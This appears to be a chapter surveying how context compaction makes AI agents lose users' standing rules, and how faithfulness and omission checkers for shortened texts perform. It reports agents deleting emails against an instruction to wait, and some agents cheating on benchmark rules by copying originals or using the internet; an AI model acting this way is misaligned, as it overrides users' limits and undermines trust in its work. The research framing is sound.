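Retention is whether the constraint is still in the compacted history, and compliance is whether the agent obeys it. The inbox experiment showed that either can occur without the other. The agent sometimes broke a rule it could see, and it left the emails alone in 47 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing from the history.

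To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues gave a model the compacted history, a new request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. A model that has never seen the constraint will still pick the right response about half the time. They therefore calculated effective retention:

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_top − c_none)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction, c_none is the rate with the full history but no constraint in it, and c_top is the rate when the constraint is stated right after the summary.

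Suppose a model complies in 50% of tests without the rule, 90% when the rule comes right after the summary, and 60% after an ordinary compaction. Then ER = (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. Compaction has preserved only a quarter of the improvement the rule could have made, even though the model still complies in most tests.

For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of the constraints in the tool-use histories survived in the text, and effective retention was somewhat lower, at 28%. Very low effective retention values mean little, because shortening a history can shift the model's answers slightly even when the constraint is gone. LLMLingua-2, for example, kept none of the constraints in those histories but still had an effective retention of 7.5%.

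Models often break rules in long histories even without compaction. In tests, the model complied only 65% of the time when it had the full tool-use history with the rule at the top, and about 98% of the time when it had a summary followed immediately by the rule. A summary that keeps the rule might therefore improve compliance, because the model has less text to read and the rule is closer to the next request.

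In a more realistic test, the model could write freely and call tools, such as one for sending email. On six of the constraints, it complied 73% of the time with the full history and 32% after compaction. Without the constraints, it complied 28% of the time, so compaction had removed nearly all of their effect.

### Why the rules get lost

Prompts that request a summary focus mostly on getting the task finished. In its default prompt, Anthropic gives continuity as the purpose and asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a model summarising its own work writes down what it needs to continue. An agent can continue deleting emails without the rule against it, which it needs, as they put it, "only to continue correctly".

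Asking the model to keep the rules in its summary helps, but most were still lost in these tests. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment lost the rule. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt about preserving every standing constraint, retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

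The other problem is that models write summaries of about the same length however much they have to summarise. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens on average for a 10,000-token history and 857 for a history ten times as long, so its summaries had room for a much smaller share of the longer history. At 10,000 tokens, the best method kept about 90% of the constraints in the tool-use histories, whereas at 100,000 the best open-weight model kept 36%.

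Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found the same pattern in four open-weight models. When the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary only tripled, from 981 tokens to 3,015, and so fell from 48% of the input's length to 3%. They think the models learned a typical summary length from their training examples, which is plausible but untested.

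The same paper also reports that models largely ignore instructions about length, but its figures are less clear-cut. For one set of 96,000-token histories, gpt-oss-120b's summaries were 0.8% of the original length when the prompt asked for a concise summary and 4.2% when it asked for a very detailed one. The detailed summaries were about five times as long, but still far too short to condense the histories.

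What a compaction keeps also depends partly on chance. When Cim and colleagues compacted the same history ten times with the same prompt, the results varied in length and content, generally more so for longer histories. An agent that still follows a rule after one compaction may therefore lose it in the next.

An instruction's position also affects whether it survives compaction. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of constraints survived when they were in the first user message of a tool-use history, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the summary request, which comes at the end, closest to the most recent instructions. An instruction like Yue's, followed by hundreds of emails, is in about the worst position. Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive by stating it more than once or calling it important.

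### What repeated compaction can guarantee

Some loss is unavoidable whenever a summary is shorter than the information it stands for. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument. Suppose two different histories, H₁ and H₂, produce the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

If two conversations are compacted to the same summary, and a later question has a different answer for each, an agent that has only the summary can't get both right. For example, one user may have said "delete the newsletters as you find them" and another "list the newsletters, but delete nothing yet". If both conversations become "Task: clearing newsletters from the inbox", the agent can't tell from the summary which user it is working for.

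Tirmazi and colleagues use this to calculate the minimum size of a summary. They treat compaction as a message from one person, who has seen the history, to another, who hears the question only after receiving the message. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let the second person answer them. Computer scientists have already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

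Suppose an agent has listed the 1,000 software packages that a program uses, out of about a million that exist, and must later tell whether any given package is on the list. A summary needs at least 10,000 bits to distinguish between all possible lists. Writing out the list with a 20-bit number for each package takes 20,000 bits, so even a perfect summariser couldn't shrink it to less than half. A real one may do far worse. In one test, Anthropic's compaction service condensed a record of 15,000 items, then answered questions about which items were included little better than by guessing, even though it had been told what the questions would be.

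This limit doesn't justify losing a side constraint such as "Delete nothing until I confirm", which takes up only a few tokens and would fit in any of the summaries described above. The constraint was lost because the summariser kept other content instead.

The theory covers a single compaction and doesn't guarantee that what survives it will survive later ones. A rule kept in the first compaction may still disappear in the fifth. Each later compaction starts from the previous version and can't restore what was lost, as with the repeated paraphrases of X-ray reports. Tirmazi and colleagues leave the rate at which errors accumulate as an open problem. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

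### Why task scores barely change

Salle and colleagues found that agents often don't do badly after compaction, even with so much missing. They ran agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

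Scores hardly changed for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction, compared with about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom filled enough of its window for its results to be informative.

These results come from a handful of tasks with two runs each, and the scores for training a language model were too variable to support a conclusion. The averages also leave out runs that produced no valid result, so they would not reflect any complete failures that compaction caused. But *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, also suggests that agents can preserve their work. Most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had calculated each time they rewrote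 their notes, though the extra writing raised costs by 1.2 to 1.8 times.

The summaries preserved the rules much less well than the scores. The instructions for rebuilding a program included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

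Averaged over all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Claude also compacted much less often, so most of the later summaries in the average must come from the GPT models, which lost more rules. The rise from 0.92 to 1.93 therefore probably overstates how quickly a single model loses rules.

Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have been the reason. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

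They then looked at 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. A model found 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened, and 81% of them survived in the next summary. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

An agent can score well after its conversation is compacted, even if it loses the user's rules, because much of the information it needs for the task is also stored outside the conversation. If it forgets what it has built, it can open the files, rerun a test, or reread the paper it is reproducing. But a user's instruction to leave the login page alone exists only in the conversation. The benchmarks also mostly score the finished product, which may look the same whether or not the agent followed the rules while making it.

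The inbox incident fits this explanation. After compaction, an agent could still list the emails in the mailbox and carry on with the task, but the instruction to wait was only in the chat. As Tom's Hardware points out, OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent wrote Yue's rule there only after the damage was done.

It also helps to explain why 81% of instructions survived in the real sessions and 17% in the other study, since about a third of those in the real sessions described what to build. But roughly 64% of the real sessions' instructions about working methods and things to leave alone also survived, which is still far more than 17%. The real sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial product, whereas most of the summarisers in the other study were small or open-weight models. The instructions in the real sessions were also part of the work, not added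 to unrelated text. The real sessions are the better guide for someone using a leading coding agent, and they suggest that about one in three instructions about methods or things to leave alone will be missing after a compaction.

### Storing the rules separately

Wang and colleagues propose storing the user's standing instructions separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for such instructions and adds any new ones to a list. After each compaction, the software places the list directly after the summary, so the summariser cannot drop a listed instruction.

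| Histories | Kept in the summary | Kept in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

The first column of figures averages the open-weight summarisers and the two simpler methods. Compliance with the list was nearly as high as when the researchers themselves added the exact rule after the summary.

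The direct overhead is small. Checking all the user's messages in a 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds with one message and about 13 seconds with about 250. The developer also has to run a second model alongside the agent, and the list takes up a little of the context window.

Wrong entries in the list could be a bigger problem than the computing time. The published procedure has no step for removing a rule that the user withdraws, so an agent might keep asking for confirmation after being told to stop. The researchers measured how many real constraints the list contained, but not how often the small model added something that was never meant as a standing rule.

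The test may also have been easier than normal use, because its constraints began with "For the rest of this session" and the small model is instructed to look for requests that would still apply if the user moved on to something unrelated. It is supposed to ignore instructions that belong only to the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to" could be either, but Yue said it about one inbox, so a strict reading would leave it off the list. The researchers didn't try the extractor in their inbox experiment or on the constraints from real software requests. In the test, it missed about 12% of constraints on actions, more than any other type.

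Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The agent in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the researchers had repeated the rule. It could do so because the delete command didn't need anyone's approval. If the software had required the user to approve each deletion, the emails would have been safe whatever the summary left out.

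## How the measures of meaning change compare on one passage

Wang and colleagues could test whether a rule had survived compaction because they knew which rule to look for. People who shorten an ordinary document seldom have such a list, so they need a more general way to compare two texts. The blood-pressure passage shows how the main measures differ:

> In our trial of 112 adults, most of them women over 60, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by about 4 mmHg on average. The trial did not include people with kidney disease. Patients should not change their dose until a doctor has approved the change.

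This was the condensation:

> In our trial of 112 adults, mostly women over 60 and none with kidney disease, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by about 4 mmHg on average. Patients need a doctor's approval before changing dose.

The summary was "In one trial, the drug may have lowered blood pressure." The drifted version was "The drug lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg in adults. Patients should talk to a doctor about their dose."

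| Measure | Condensation | Summary | Drifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its words found in the source | 81% | 90% | 84% |
| Share of the source's words it keeps | 71% | 22% | 39% |
| Does the source entail it? | yes | yes | no |
| Does it entail the source? | yes | no | no |
| Questions about the source answered correctly, out of 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Details kept intact, out of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
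| Does it sound more certain than the source? | no | no | yes |

The percentages are simple counts. The other entries are the answers a careful reader would give, and a program might get them wrong.

### Shared words

The percentages come from counting each different word once and treating "doctor's" as "doctor". The source has 41 different words. Of the condensation's 36 different words, 29 also appear in the source, as do 9 of the summary's 10 and 16 of the drifted version's 19.

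- share of its words found in the source: 29/36 = 81%, 9/10 = 90%, 16/19 = 84%
- share of the source's words it keeps: 29/41 = 71%, 9/41 = 22%, 16/41 = 39%

The condensation does worst on the first count because it uses new words, such as "mostly" and "approval", for the same content. The drifted version has only three new words, "lowers", "talk" and "to". One of its matches is accidental, because "about" means "approximately" in the source but introduces what the patient should discuss in the drifted version. The sentence "The drug may not have lowered blood pressure" would score 100%, since "not" occurs elsewhere in the passage.

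The second count does separate the condensation from the summary, but mainly because the condensation is longer. It also ranks the drifted version above the summary.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o replace a few words in each sentence of some human-written summaries to make them false, and the ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores barely fell. In the tests of memory tokens, word overlap rose with the size of the compressor, but the largest compressors preserved meaning worst.

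Word overlap can still work better than a more sophisticated measure used on the wrong kind of text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that simple measures such as word overlap did better at checking short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews than most of the trained measures, which had been trained on other kinds of text.

### Entailment in both directions

In 2021, entailment programs worked well on pairs of sentences but poorly on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, therefore split the source and the summary into sentences and scored every pairing. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

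score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E(i, j)

The program scores each summary sentence by the source sentence that supports it best, then averages those scores. In one example, the three sentences of a summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which averages to 0.67. The source doesn't support the third sentence. When the program compared the whole document with the whole summary in one step, it gave a score of 0.91 and missed the error.

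The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a summariser can improve it by leaving out anything doubtful. Deleting the third sentence, for example, raises it to 0.985. In the trial passage, the first source sentence entails the whole summary, so the summary passes. The condensation passes too. Most faithfulness measures for summaries check only whether the source entails the shorter text, so they can't distinguish a condensation from a summary.

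Testing whether each output entails the source does distinguish the condensation from the summary. The condensation entails all three source sentences, apart from the small differences in wording noted earlier, while the summary entails none of them in full. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports a similar split in tests of existing measures, where those designed for coverage didn't capture faithfulness and vice versa.

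A checker that compares single sentences could also reject a good condensation. The condensation's first sentence combines the result with the absence of kidney disease, which the source states in separate sentences, so neither source sentence alone entails the combined one. Merging sentences is one of the main ways to save words, so a checker has to compare each sentence of the condensation with several source sentences at once.

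### Google's rule for a good shortening

In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues at Google (2023) tested entailment in both directions when they trained a model to rewrite text. Their benchmark includes 102 texts for models to shorten, with a human version of each. The human versions had an average length ratio of 0.8 and an entailment score of 1 in both directions, so by this measure they were condensations.

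For training, the researchers sorted the model's own rewrites into good and bad ones. A shortened text counted as good only if it met these conditions, among others:

- the source entails the output with a score of at least 0.7
- the output entails the source with a score of at least 0.7
- the length ratio is at most 0.6

A summary that drops most of the source should fail the second condition, which a one-way check would not include. But a typical human shortening from the benchmark and the condensation of the trial passage would both fail the third. The rule also required more than three times as much rewording as the human versions contained on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for cutting and rewording more than people did, while accepting a weaker match in meaning.

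Across the whole benchmark, which also covers tasks such as paraphrasing and expanding a text, the human rewrites scored 0.94 for entailment from source to output and 0.95 from output to source. The best RewriteLM model scored 0.96 and 0.87, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored 0.95 and 0.87. The models matched people on faithfulness but lost more of the content, a difference that appears only in the output-to-source scores.

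### Questions the source can answer

Another approach is to write questions, answer them from both texts and compare the answers. According to Laban and colleagues, some early versions generated questions from the summary, which tests faithfulness, and others from the document, which tests coverage. QuestEval, from 2021, did both.

A program that writes its questions from the trial summary might ask what the drug may have lowered. The source gives the same answer, blood pressure, so the summary gets full marks. Questions written from the source give a very different result:

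| Question | Source and condensation | Summary | Drifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people took part? | 112 adults | no answer | no answer |
| Who were most of them? | women over 60 | no answer | no answer |
| Did any have kidney disease? | no | no answer | no answer |
| Did the drug lower blood pressure? | it may have | it may have | yes |
| By how much? | about 4 mmHg on average | no answer | 4 mmHg |
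| What comes before a change of dose? | a doctor must approve | no answer | talk to a doctor |

The drifted version answers three questions, all wrongly or incompletely. A program that scores answers by shared words would give it partial credit for two of them. "4 mmHg" contains two of the five words in "about 4 mmHg on average" and no others, for an F1 score of 0.57. "Talk to a doctor" shares two of its four words with "a doctor must approve", for a score of 0.5. The total is 1.07, slightly more than the summary's 1.

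The choice of questions matters just as much. If the fourth question were "What does the drug lower?", both texts would give the answer "blood pressure", and no question would test whether the hedge had been kept.

### A list of claims

FActScore, introduced in 2023, splits a generated text into short factual claims and checks each one separately. Its developers used it on biographies written by language models. Applied to a summary, this method tests whether the claims are faithful to the source. To test coverage, you split the source into claims instead and check whether the summary includes them.

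The seven details compared in the opening section are such a list for the trial passage, and the summary keeps only one of them, "may".

A claim list is the most informative measure because it shows what the shorter version leaves out, but the list itself must be accurate. Someone splitting the first sentence might write "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the effect was about 4 mmHg", which drops the hedge before any checking begins. A simple count also gives losing "about" the same weight as losing the instruction about the dose.

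*OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, gives each sentence in the record two scores. The first estimates the sentence's importance by how likely a clinician would be to include it in a summary, based on clinicians' past summaries. The second records whether the new summary omits the sentence, reflects it indirectly or states it directly. Evaluating a summary requires both scores, but a condensation should keep everything except repetition, so only the second score matters there. The "indirectly" category is risky for instructions, because a checker could decide that "talk to a doctor" indirectly reflects the need for approval.

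Effective retention, the measure used for agents' rules, tests behaviour because even a complete list doesn't show whether a reader would act on the instruction.

### A judge with one question

Researchers can also ask a model judge about a single property, as Belem and colleagues did with certainty. A good judge would rate the drifted version of the trial passage as more certain than the source, and the condensation and the summary as equally certain. Its ratings would not show that the summary had dropped the instruction about the dose, because the question is only about certainty.

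*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks the evaluation of a summary into many such questions. Six are about certainty, including whether the summary drops words like "may" and so overstates a conclusion. Each question must be checked separately against human readers' judgments, as the certainty judge had to be.

A model's scores need to be compared with people's ratings, because even a reasonable question can give useless answers. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) asked a model to score the conciseness of answers from 0 to 10 and found no significant correlation with people's ratings (−0.11). When asked which of two answers was more concise, the model agreed with people only 39% of the time.

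Measuring how far a model could shorten each answer worked better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.63. The score averages three shortened versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the original sentences, and the original without its unnecessary words. But averaging them treats summarising and condensing as the same thing. The trial condensation has almost no unnecessary words, yet the ten-word summary is only 28% of its length. The condensation would therefore look wordy unless the researchers' separate check on meaning excluded the summary. The study was also small, with three human raters and answers about 50 Wikipedia pages.

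### How often checkers agree with people

Researchers usually rank faithfulness checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. The SummaC method scored 74.4% in 2021 on six sets of human-labelled summaries.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared small trained checkers with general models on four datasets. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%. On the hardest dataset, FaithBench, the best result was 68.8%. *FaithBench* (2024) contains article summaries on which earlier checkers had often disagreed, and when it was released, most of the checkers its developers tested scored close to 50%.

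OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% on FaithBench when Tamber and colleagues showed it nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people had marked in them. This method is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but someone checking a new document won't have nine annotated summaries of it.

The best results in November 2026 were only slightly higher, though on different data. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a system that combines three models on LLM-AggreFact, a public test with 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. The system scored 79.5%, level with the best published checker. Its results ranged from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another.

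Balanced accuracy can hide a checker's tendency to accept too many claims. Two of the models in GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Suppose a document contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A checker with those rates would catch about seven of the 10 unsupported claims, miss the other three, and wrongly flag about 10 of the 90 supported ones. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

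### Human labels that overlook one bad sentence

These figures assume the human labels are correct. But Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people often accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful, even though by the usual definition one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

Five models judged each sentence, and the sentence scores were combined in two ways. The minimum fails the whole text if any sentence is unfaithful, while the mean gives credit for the faithful ones. If two sentences out of three are faithful, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. On two of four benchmarks, the mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five.

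Model errors could explain some of this, since one wrong sentence score changes the minimum much more than the mean. The researchers therefore also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

A checker can score lower for finding a real error that the human annotators missed. SummaC also averages over sentences, so it may agree with people partly because both score errors leniently. This matters for shortened documents, where a reader may rely on the one sentence whose meaning changed.

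### Omissions

Checkers are much worse at noticing missing content. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest case in *AbsenceBench*, where the checker sees both versions of a text.

Fu and colleagues gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best average F1 score was 71%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each word to other words in the input, has nothing to link to where text is missing.

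Those models are now old, and a simple file comparison would solve the task perfectly because the remaining lines hadn't changed. The task is harder when the text has been rewritten. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts. The two notes in each pair differed by one error, either an omission or something added or altered. A model judge read the transcript and scored each note separately.

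In pairs where one note had added or altered content, eight versions of the judge gave that note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time. A judge that gave a single yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness scored exactly 50%, as expected, because an omission doesn't make the rest of the note unfaithful. Asking about completeness as well helped only a little. When judging single notes, the best version flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

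Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking each against the note worked better. One system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that told a model to do both steps, with time to reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, although in some of those notes the missing fact appeared elsewhere.

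The eight judges answered without reasoning first, which probably made their results worse. A judge from another model family also did better on single notes, though it still had much more trouble detecting omissions than other errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors.

A simpler fact-checking method flagged 98.7% of the complete notes because it listed about 62 facts per consultation, many of which real notes leave out. This made it useless for clinical notes, which are partly summaries. In a condensation, a missing fact is an error, so a similarly strict check would be appropriate if the list were accurate.

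### Hedges and other qualifications

Human-written reference texts can be a poor standard for judging whether a model keeps hedges. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one consultation, the clinician said "I think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A measure that compares outputs with such notes could give a model a lower score for keeping "I think".

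*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested whether checkers could detect when a particular fact was missing from a meeting summary. It used 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, and in 24 pairs the fact was a qualification. It measured how often a checker gave the higher omission score to the summary without the fact, where 0.5 is chance. Looking for the exact words scored 0.512, and using an entailment program to check whether the summary entailed the fact scored 0.640.

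Their own method changes the source instead of searching the summary. A language model calculates how probable the summary is given the original source, then how probable it is after one fact in the source has changed:

Δ = ℓ(O | S) − ℓ(O | S′)

Here S is the source, S′ is the changed source, O is the output and ℓ is the average log probability of the output's tokens. Changing "about 4 mmHg" in the trial passage to "about 9 mmHg" should make the condensation much less probable but hardly affect the probability of the summary, which has no figure. A small Δ therefore suggests that the output omits the fact.

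This method scored 0.764 to 0.825 across four models. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities, and after the researchers subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from sensitivity to wording. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can't find an omission that nobody thought of.

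Embeddings, which mixed style with meaning in the study of student essays, are of little use here. In *Focus On Facts* (2026), the embedding similarity between a source and its summary correlated only 0.21 with experts' ratings of consistency. The correlation was 0.02 for an embedding program trained to be more sensitive to facts, probably because it gave faithful summaries lower scores for leaving things out.

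### Long documents

When a source is long, a checker has to find the relevant passage before it can compare anything. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six measures on summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar source sentences and some surrounding text. The measure then scored the summary sentence against each retrieved passage, and the best score counted.

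GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to keep them accurate, such as paraphrasing, shortening them further or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. A reliable measure would give nearly the same score before and after. The scores from all six measures changed to some extent. Scores from AlignScore, a trained checker, fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores were the most stable, but it had trouble with negatives.

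Some of these changes in score may have been justified, since models asked to paraphrase often alter the meaning. The researchers checked the rewrites with an entailment program, which can make mistakes. But a measure that falls whenever a text gets shorter will give good condensations scores that are too low.

The measures were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Condensing tends to produce such sentences because it merges points that were separate in the source. Retrieving more of the surrounding text helped in some subjects but not all. On LLM-AggreFact, the six best published checkers scored 64% to 68% on summaries of full-length news articles, compared with averages of 78% to 79.5% across all eleven datasets. GauntletScore scored 76% on the news summaries, but Hobbs and Hinson tested it only on whether the source supported each claim, so a summary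 that left out half the article could still pass.

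## Listing what must survive before cutting

A checker finds omissions more easily when it has a list of facts to look for. Some methods make this list before shortening the text, so it can also guide the cutting. The small model that stored users' standing instructions outside an agent's compacted history did this for one kind of content. The same approach can cover every claim and instruction in a text.

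### Turning a text into commitments

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose a method called Context Codec for shortening prompts and chat histories. They define a commitment as anything in the text that could make a later answer right or wrong, such as a decision, a preference or a ban. A model or a set of rules turns each commitment into a record, which they call an atom. This is the record for "no external libraries" in a request for a computer program:

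| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| type | constraint |
| subject | external libraries |
| predicate | allowed |
| value | false |
| modality | must |
| scope | the program the model is writing |
| source | the user's third message |
| confidence that the record is right | 0.96 |
| cost of losing it | 5 (the highest) |

"Don't use libs" would produce the same subject, predicate and value, so a program can detect that the two phrases mean the same thing and that "libraries allowed" conflicts with them.

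The software ranks the atoms by relevance and risk, writes them in a compact form, and then decodes the result to check whether the critical ones are still there. If they aren't, or if confidence is low, it includes the original wording, allows a longer text or doesn't compress at all. The main measure is coverage, here the share of critical atoms on the list that someone can recover from the short version.

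Trukhina and Vashkelis tried this on five cases of their own, with 12 to 15 critical commitments each. Free prose cut the length by 68% on average but kept only 61% of the commitments. Prose that carefully stated each commitment kept them all but cut the length by only 24%. In one case, a user planning a trip to Lisbon liked bookshops and viewpoints but didn't want a rental car or distant lodgings. The sample prose summary kept both likes but left out both restrictions.

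The perfect score is weak evidence, because the same two people wrote the lists, wrote the short versions and scored them. It shows little more than that someone with a list can write a text that includes every item.

### Asking another model to recover the list

In a follow-up from May, *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) gave the short versions to a model that had not seen the originals and asked it to rebuild the atoms. They again used five cases of their own.

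| Format | Tokens saved | Critical commitments recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 19.1% | 96.1% |
| Typed notation | 8.7% | 95.5% |
| JSON, a standard data format | −3.4% | 94.4% |
| Abbreviated typed notation | 39.4% | 87.8% |
| Shorthand, such as "LIS/4d/Oct.early" | 46.5% | 79.4% |
| Shorthand with emoji | 34.7% | 68.4% |

Careful prose had the best recovery, so keeping commitments doesn't require a special notation, though one may make them easier for a program to check.

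The scoring could miss some of the changes that matter most. It gives 0.4 for a matching subject, 0.2 for the predicate, 0.3 for the value and 0.1 for the type, and accepts a total of 0.72. Modality and scope don't count, so "must" could become "may" without affecting the score. A matching subject, predicate and type already add up to 0.70, so a value that only slightly resembles the original might be enough to pass. The published shorthand for the Lisbon trip widens the scope in this way. The careful prose excludes "nightlife-heavy plans and rental car", but the shorthand has "NO:nightlife,car", which could also rule out a quiet bar or a taxi.

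Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend using shorthand only for predictable, low-risk content. Exact numbers, negations, refusals, and legal or medical facts would go in a protected section, along with anything doubtful. Protecting a preference for bookshops by mistake makes the text slightly longer, but a severe allergy written in shorthand could be lost. This is sensible, but they tested each format on whole texts and didn't test the combination.

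### Conversations cut to a tenth, with the originals kept

Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, used a much shorter list on a much larger set of texts. These were 14,340 exchanges from 4,182 conversations between one software developer and the coding agent Claude Code. For each exchange, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one or two sentences about what the developer and the agent had done or decided, reusing their terms. It then copied one concrete detail exactly, such as a number, an error message or a file path. An exchange about a slow database might become "Fixed the connection pool timeout by raising the limit", followed by "pool_timeout=30".

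The average exchange shrank from 371 tokens to 38, about a tenth of its length. Lewis reports an elevenfold reduction for the whole history, partly because the software skipped exchanges under 100 characters.

Lewis then used 201 queries to test whether searches could still find the right conversation. A search scored 1 if the first perfectly relevant result was at the top, ½ if it was second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The best search of the distilled text averaged 0.717, or 96% of the 0.745 for the best search of the full text. Searching both together scored 0.759.

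Searches by meaning did not get significantly worse with the distilled text, but keyword searches got worse in all 20 comparisons. Keyword searches depend on rare terms, and only 27% of the rarest terms in each exchange survived. The search scores are also based on noisy relevance grades. The five small models that assigned the grades agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.175 out of 1).

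The 96% measures how well searches worked, not how much of the content survived. If an exchange settled three numbers, the distilled version might keep only one. This does little harm in Lewis's system because the distilled text is an index, and a search returns the original conversation. But ordinary compaction leaves the agent with only the summary. Lewis suggests that agents could carry the distilled text and look up the original when they need more, but didn't test how well that would work.

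### A guarantee about important sentences

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues prove how often their summarisation method will keep the important parts of a document (*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, NeurIPS 2025). A model scores every sentence for importance, and the program copies the sentences that reach a threshold. The proof depends on how they choose that threshold.

The method starts with 100 documents whose important sentences are already known. For each document, it finds the highest score threshold that keeps a chosen share of those sentences. Suppose a document has five important sentences, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the aim is to keep 80% of them. Four sentences must be kept, so the threshold can be as high as 0.6.

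They then sort the 100 thresholds. If the user accepts failure on 20% of documents, they pick the 20th lowest. The highest safe threshold for a new document of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in this ranking. The chosen threshold is too high only if it falls in one of the lowest 20, and the chance of that is 20/101, just under 20%. In general,

P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

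where β is the share to keep and α is the accepted failure rate.

The guarantee assumes that new documents resemble the 100 used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover contracts if the threshold was set on earnings calls. It also depends on which sentences the people or programs doing the labelling considered important. Because the guarantee is an average over many documents, a reader can't use it to tell whether a particular document is a failure. When β is 0.8, even a document that counts as a success can lose one in five of its important sentences.

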